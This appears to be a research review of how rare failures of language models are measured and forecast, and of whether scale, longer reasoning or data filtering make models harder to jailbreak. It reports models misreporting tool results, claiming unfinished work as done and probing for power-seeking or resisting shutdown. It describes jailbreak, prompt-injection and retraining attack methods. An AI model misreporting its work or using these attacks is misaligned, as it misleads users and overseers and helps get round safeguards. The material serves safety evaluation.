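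If a model answers 1,000 prompts without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion prompts. Lowering that upper limit to one in a billion would take 3 billion prompts without a failure. The limit applies only to prompts from the same source, so answering 1,000 cookery questions without failing gives no limit for questions about medicine or for an attacker's prompts.

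The 3 million is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be safe can lead to worse predictions and decisions. For example, a developer that compared two models by their upper limits would favour whichever it had tested more.

Estimating a small failure rate takes even more prompts than showing that it is below a given limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

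### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations are the best source of prompts for measuring everyday failures, but a new model has none before its release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation to address this. Its researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 unwanted behaviours. After the release, the researchers check the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the rates with those from the simulation.

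Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claims to have finished work that it has not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
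| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

All 20 behaviours together occurred in at most 1.4% of GPT-5.4's answers, and in fewer if some answers showed more than one. Unsafe answers about self-harm were rare, at 3.7 per 100,000, but a billion answers would still include 37,000 of them at that rate. Some users were presumably trying to provoke the model, so the rates may be lower among users who were not. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

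In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The median error over several releases was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The simulation forecast that the rate of the browser trick would fall with GPT-5.4, but the rate tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

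Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as how the model's tools behaved. After they corrected for these differences, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 2.5, which came from changes in what users were asking.

The simulation predicted real use better than the challenging prompts did. Across three releases, both methods gave a forecast in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven. Including smaller changes narrows the gap, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

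Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was mainly useful for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, where it beat the simpler forecast in eight of 11 cases. A developer cannot know in advance which behaviours those will be. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, although the researchers revised them after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

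Models can hardly tell the simulation from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of those from conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would therefore have little chance to do so in the simulation.

Very rare failures still can't be detected reliably, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. On their assumptions, this rules out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000, but one just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion answers.

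### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Two prompts can both get a good answer even though one had a one in ten chance of a bad answer and the other a one in a billion chance. A count of failures does not show this difference, which Jones and colleagues use to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer is bad, and work out how the highest p should grow as the number of prompts increases.

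They first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. A p of 1% gives a score of −1.53, and a p of 50% gives 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this form.

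Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b,

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The published formula has −b instead of +b, apparently by mistake.) The worst prompt's score therefore rises by the same amount every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score represents one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents one in 100.

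Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the worst of 1,000 has 5%. The score then rises by 0.43, from −1.53 to −1.10. Adding 0.43 for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and converting the score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
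|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −1.10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | −0.67 | 14% |
| 100,000 | −0.24 | 28% |

None of the 1,000 test prompts failed more than 5% of the time, but among 100,000 prompts, the developer should expect one that fails more than a quarter of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence. When they used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.

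Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is. About a third of the forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A single fixed sentence is a crude proxy for harmful help, because the model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each question and checked them for a key term. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which no question in the sample failed half the time but a later one did.

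These questions were meant to draw out harmful information, so the results describe a simple attacker more than an ordinary user. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind companies use to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by five percentage points on average. It is uncertain how well such choices predict what a model would do in a real task.

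Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt fails often, because small risks add up over many prompts.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the billions of messages that a popular chatbot receives. They also fit the line to only ten scores, so a different sample of prompts can give a noticeably different forecast. And the forecasts are reliable only if future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't be the case if users find new uses for the model or attackers change tactics.

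### Making rare failures common

Instead of extrapolating, a tester can make failures more common in the test and correct for this afterwards. This works best when failures cluster, as Kim and colleagues found they do in school maths problems. They took nine problems and changed the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, a juggler has a certain number of golf balls, and a fraction of them are blue. The fraction was 2/7 in 82% of the versions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong. Kim and colleagues asked each question many times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong, so these were not random slips.

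The correction is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. Suppose a tester builds questions from 100 equally likely numbers, and the model fails half the time on one of them and never on the others. The true failure rate is 0.5%. If the tester uses the bad number in half of the questions instead of one in 100, 25% of the answers are wrong. But the bad number now comes up 50 times as often as it should, so the tester counts each failure as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is again 0.5%, but it is based on 50 times as many failures from the same number of questions.

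Kim and colleagues' program learns which values to favour from the failures it finds. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many runs as random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. On one problem, it estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often. The program can't learn until it has found some failures, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few.

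Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to answers instead of questions. They keep the prompt fixed and alter the model's internal numbers to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

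If an answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the original model and a 1 in 10 chance under the unsafe version, each appearance in samples from the unsafe version counts as 1/1,000. The answer would appear about 50 times in 500 of these samples, for a weighted total of 0.05, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of never seeing it. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

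They also found that rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to comply, even when the rewording isn't meant to have that effect. They had the chatbot Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the small open model Phi-4 would comply was about one in a million. For the most effective rewording, it was 19%. The lowest estimates are uncertain because the researchers could check them only against 10,000 ordinary samples, but a jump to 19% is far too large to be a sampling error. The failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails on the subject. However, the researchers could use the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risks among the remaining 70%.

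The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders cannot use it on closed chatbots. Angell and colleagues tested it on small models that do not reason before answering, and used a judge model to decide which answers were harmful. They also needed examples of harmful answers to build and tune the unsafe version, and these are hard to get if the behaviour is extremely rare.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples, because it trains a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. The researchers estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, about 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. They chose simple events, such as certain words appearing in the output, because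 they could work out the true probability independently. Nobody can yet do that for a dangerous behaviour in a leading chatbot, so it is unclear whether the method would be as accurate there.

The best method also depends on which kind of error is worse. Parulekar and Liu compared two methods on very small models. The method that tended to overestimate the probability of rare events did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety inspector might. The other was usually better when both kinds of error counted about equally.

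### The same model with different prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes RareTrap, a method that works on closed chatbots because it needs only prompts and answers. The researchers used it to study runaway answers, which go on for thousands of tokens and waste computing power. Their prompts are random strings of about 40 tokens, generated with the help of a small open model.

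RareTrap splits one rare event into several more common ones. With GPT-5.4, Eshra and colleagues started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest answers, all of at least 3,706 tokens. They then made small changes to these prompts, keeping only changes that still produced answers at least that long. In the resulting set, 13.1% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a runaway answer is therefore

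0.1 × 0.131 = 1.3%.

In nearly all of these cases, GPT-5.4 used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which needed more rounds, the estimate was 0.03%. A safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude, which may account for part of the difference.

All 12 models produced runaway answers, but at very different rates. On the same random prompts, the rate was 0.4% for Qwen3-14B and 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. A single model's rate also depended heavily on how the researchers generated the prompts, so each figure applies to a particular prompt distribution. Nemotron-9B produced runaway answers in 54.5% of cases when they used its own token embeddings, and in 0.9% when they used those of a small Qwen model.

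The figures from Eshra and colleagues are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or one model before and after a repair. The researchers say the figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use, since hardly anyone sends a chatbot random tokens. Direct sampling confirmed the estimates in the four cases the researchers checked, but they did not check the smallest estimates.

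Testers would have to combine these techniques with real conversations to estimate how often very rare failures occur in real use. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they naturally occur, then correcting the estimate for the extra replays. They point out that this method would still miss failures that old conversations cannot trigger, such as misuse of a tool that the previous model did not have.

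## Are larger models harder to jailbreak?

Greater size could make a model harder or easier to jailbreak. Larger models no longer make many of the mistakes that odd prompts exposed, and they may be better at recognising what a request is really for. But they can also decode ciphers or follow complicated instructions that smaller models would not understand.

Companies' chatbots are poorly suited to testing whether larger models are harder to jailbreak, because a new model usually differs from the old one in safety training and filters as well as size. The best evidence comes from families of small open models that differ in little except their number of parameters.

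### Size on its own

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two words is longer. An attack succeeded if it made the model mislabel a text it had previously labelled correctly, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. Even the smallest models could do most of the tasks. The 7.6-million-parameter Pythia model, which is far too small to serve as a chatbot, recognised spam with 98% accuracy.

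Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. The first chose the tokens at random, the second built the string step by step, keeping the most promising candidates, and the third optimised the string using the target model's internal values.

Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the optimisation attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of the four tasks Howe and colleagues gave them.

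The pattern was clearer when the researchers sent harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5. The attack succeeded less often as the models got larger. The chat versions had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

### Training on attacks

To test this, Howe and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and repeats. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

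Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But each round takes more computing power on a larger model, so they needed more overall.

Larger models were also better protected when the attack changed slightly. After training on attack strings at the end of a text, they kept most of their protection when the string appeared a little before the end, while smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

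Attackers can also spend more, so Howe and colleagues compared how fast the two sides gain. Let D be the computing power that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computing power that an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. With both on logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly on a straight line,

log A = k log D + c,

which means that A is proportional to D^k. Suppose k is 0.5. If the defender spends four times as much, the attacker has to spend only twice as much to get back to 2%. If both spend four times as much, the attacker has more than enough and succeeds more often. The two sides would keep pace only if k were 1. Howe and colleagues found that k was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gained faster.

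However, the lines for larger models were higher, meaning that with the same training compute, a larger model took more compute to attack. If this continues, a large enough model will take more compute to attack than to defend, even if k stays below 1. The comparison also leaves out repeated attacks. Howe and colleagues optimised every attack for a single text, so an attacker would have to use more compute for each new text, whereas the defender trains the model once.

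### What size costs the attacker

A larger model can take more computation to attack without being much harder to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to jailbreak three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Attack | Computing for 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Computing for 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within ten steps, smallest and largest |
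|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99%, 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99%, 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99%, 94% |

Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each calculation takes about 15 times as much compute. The optimisation attack also became less successful on larger models, but the template attack, which needs little compute, worked nearly as well on the largest model as on the smallest.

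An attacker can avoid some of the extra computation by preparing the attack on a small model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and sent them to the larger Qwen3-8B, the strings succeeded for 15% of requests. The success rate soon levelled off as they used more computing power.

How a developer trains a model can matter more than its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released it after each stage of training. The template attack succeeded on every request against the version with only the initial training. Its success rate fell to 50% after the model learned from example answers, then rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers and 90% after training that rewarded correct solutions to checkable problems. The other two attacks also became more successful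 after the example stage, so the finished model was easier to jailbreak than an earlier version of the same size.

Comparisons between different companies' models are harder to interpret. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With only seven models, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.79 to be significant, so a real effect is still possible. But size didn't fully determine which models were safer, since the attacks succeeded for 62% of prompts on Mistral-7B and 31% on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

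The ranking also depended on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest jailbreak success rate of the seven models (40.8%) under a judge that searched for refusal phrases, but the second lowest (18.4%) under a judge model. The phrase judge counted at least 49 of Llama's refusals as successful jailbreaks because they contained curly apostrophes and it recognised only straight ones. The judge model has problems too, since Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked it against human labels and it was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test.

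### From small models to today's systems

The small-model studies are good evidence about the effect of size itself. The spam task alone shows that adding parameters does not always make a model more robust. The results are also relevant to the filters around a chatbot, because these are classifiers too.

The same studies are much weaker evidence of how leading chatbots will fare. The prediction that defenders may gain an advantage in the long run assumes that a trend continues far beyond the largest model tested. The evidence for it also comes from one type of defence and from optimisation attacks, which outsiders cannot run directly on closed chatbots. A classifier can fail only by giving a wrong label, whereas an attacker can coax a chatbot over several messages or piece together its partial answers.

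Competitions provide evidence about leading models, although these models differ in much more than size. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan AI held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while using simulated tools such as email or medical records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

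Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, used data from a competition with Gray Swan to compare models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The summary of his talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), reports an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.3). More capable models were slightly harder to break on average, but a model's score would be little help in predicting its robustness.

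Comparisons of individual models also show that size and capability do not reliably predict robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o and better on capability tests, but the difference in robustness was much smaller. The small models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness.

Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted work by companies, such as separate filters and extra training against attacks. In one case, his team broke a model in ten minutes but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later, a much bigger increase than expected from the trend with capability.

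A later competition also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, participants had to make the model carry out hidden instructions without telling the user. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also highly capable. Participants chose which models to attack and could reuse what they had learned, so these rates are not exact measures of robustness.

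A new model can have the same weakness as its predecessor. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so a more capable successor with the same weakness can give an attacker better help.

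### More time to think

Longer reasoning before each answer is another kind of scale that might make models more robust. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In one experiment, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage, in which an attacker tried to make them answer "42". When the models reasoned for long enough, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in web pages.

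Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker could usually get useful material in a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often removed the harmful purpose from the request, so that answering no longer clearly broke the rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it isn't enough on its own to settle what an unclear rule should allow.

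Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. Participants needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. The extra reasoning appears to have roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but attacks still succeeded at every level. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts.

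In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning limit for open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

Longer reasoning can also create a risk if attackers can read it. A model may write down a secret or dangerous detail while reasoning, even if it leaves that detail out of the final answer. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues counted malicious text in the reasoning as a failure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% at the lowest limit on reasoning length to below 20% at the highest.

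*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, so developers can't count on extra reasoning to make up for weak adversarial training.

Longer reasoning often fails to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, partly because the model may have settled on an answer before it starts reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, read the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. A simple classifier given only this state predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with 76 to 88% accuracy (weighting refusals and compliance equally). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the model appeared to be weighing both sides.

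Ri and colleagues also compared models' answers to harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97% of the prompts. Reasoning made three models more willing to help with both kinds of request and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, but it didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Reasoning seems more useful when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful aim through long texts. GPT-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. At low effort, it often put the pieces together but failed to recognise the result as harmful.

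### When the attacker improves too

Attackers can also use better models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models would not refuse. The attacking models then used four methods that imitate human jailbreakers, with up to 25 attempts per request.

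More capable models were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. What mattered most was the gap between the two. Let a and t be the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, written as fractions. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

δ = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t)),

which is positive when the attacker is more capable. For a typical target, the attack success rate q then follows

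log(q/(1 − q)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Panfilov and colleagues use this curve to forecast that people will become less effective at jailbreaking as models improve. They assume a human attacker would score 89.8% on the test. The formula then gives a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score and 11% against one that scores 95%.

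This forecast is much more optimistic than the competition data, but both can be right. Panfilov and colleagues included models with only a billion parameters, and a pattern across such a wide range of sizes can be hard to see among leading models alone. Their attackers were also weaker than the strongest targets and, unlike people, did not carry what they learned from one request to the next. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people broke defences that automated attacks had not.

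The curve also doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, because the more capable targets may have received more safety training. Four early Llama models were far harder to jailbreak than their test scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, while later Llama models fit the general trend again. A weaker model with strong protection can therefore be safer than a more capable model without it.

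*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) also found large differences among capable targets. Four reasoning models attacked nine other models in conversations of up to ten turns. For all but two of the 70 harmful requests, at least one attacker got detailed harmful help from at least one target. DeepSeek-V3 gave such help for 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.86%. GPT-4o, at 61%, was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1 70B, at 33%.

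Some attacking models also did much better than others. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target for 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, mainly because it kept revealing its tactics. A large model is therefore not necessarily a good attacker. These percentages don't measure how often an attack works on a particular target.

AI systems can also invent better attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents studied existing attack algorithms, then wrote and tested new ones. The best outperformed more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaking and prompt injection. The agents did much worse without earlier methods to build on. Their algorithms need access to a model's internal numbers, although some also worked on models they were not designed for.

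A chatbot can therefore become easier to jailbreak even if its developer changes nothing, because attackers get better models and methods. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

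## Do cleaner training data and safety training remove failures?

A chatbot may fail to give instructions for making a poison gas because it never learned them, or because it has learned to refuse. An attacker may get past a refusal by rewording the request, but rewording can't extract information that the model never learned and can't work out.

Safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, says this training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Researchers test whether an ability is missing or only hidden by retraining the model on text about the subject and seeing how quickly the ability returns.

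A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still try to help, though, and answer a dangerous question with confident nonsense. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have counted that answer as harmful. Removing knowledge can therefore eliminate all failures only if failure means giving accurate help.

### Leaving dangerous text out

Erasing knowledge from a finished model is difficult, so some developers filter the training text instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on such biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, 8.4% of those in the main training stage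 and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. Running the term filter and the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They did no worse overall on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

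Anthropic's researchers reported a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

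of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. But even the unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, so the experiment reveals little about how much a filter would take from a model that knows the subject well.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues also found that a good score on a small test does not guarantee a good filter. Their classifier that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents they had generated for the test. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

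Outsiders can't tell how well companies' own filters work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect.

Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but need no special knowledge to insult somebody or agree to a harmful request. A model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

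### Facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts it is given. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. The filter removed facts about one subject, but the models still learned from the remaining text how to find answers in a passage. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up what its training left out. The researchers point out that users could do the same search themselves, although a chatbot might also explain a paper they don't understand.

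The researchers could block this with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with this training did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. But when they retrained the models on the dangerous subject and supplied the abstract, every defence failed, alone or in combination.

### How long ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Defences that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the biology removed from their training data. Even retraining on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, one such defence, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

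The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text on the subject to be harder to get. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they contain nothing truly dangerous.

Follow-up studies in 2026 compared language models of different sizes, though none larger than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing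 power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. With both methods, this gap was wider for larger models.

Larger filtered models thus fall further behind unfiltered ones, but they may catch up quickly with retraining. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine. They measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needs before it predicts such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They compared filtering alone with two additions to it, unlearning and suppression. Unlearning tries to erase what remains after training. Suppression happens during training, and after every 50 ordinary steps it adds one that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

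| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Retraining the largest model took about 20 times as much data after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression caused little loss on general text. But the retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

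These figures don't necessarily contradict the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles, and so predict them better, long before it can answer questions about the facts. The filtering figures therefore don't measure how soon a model becomes dangerous.

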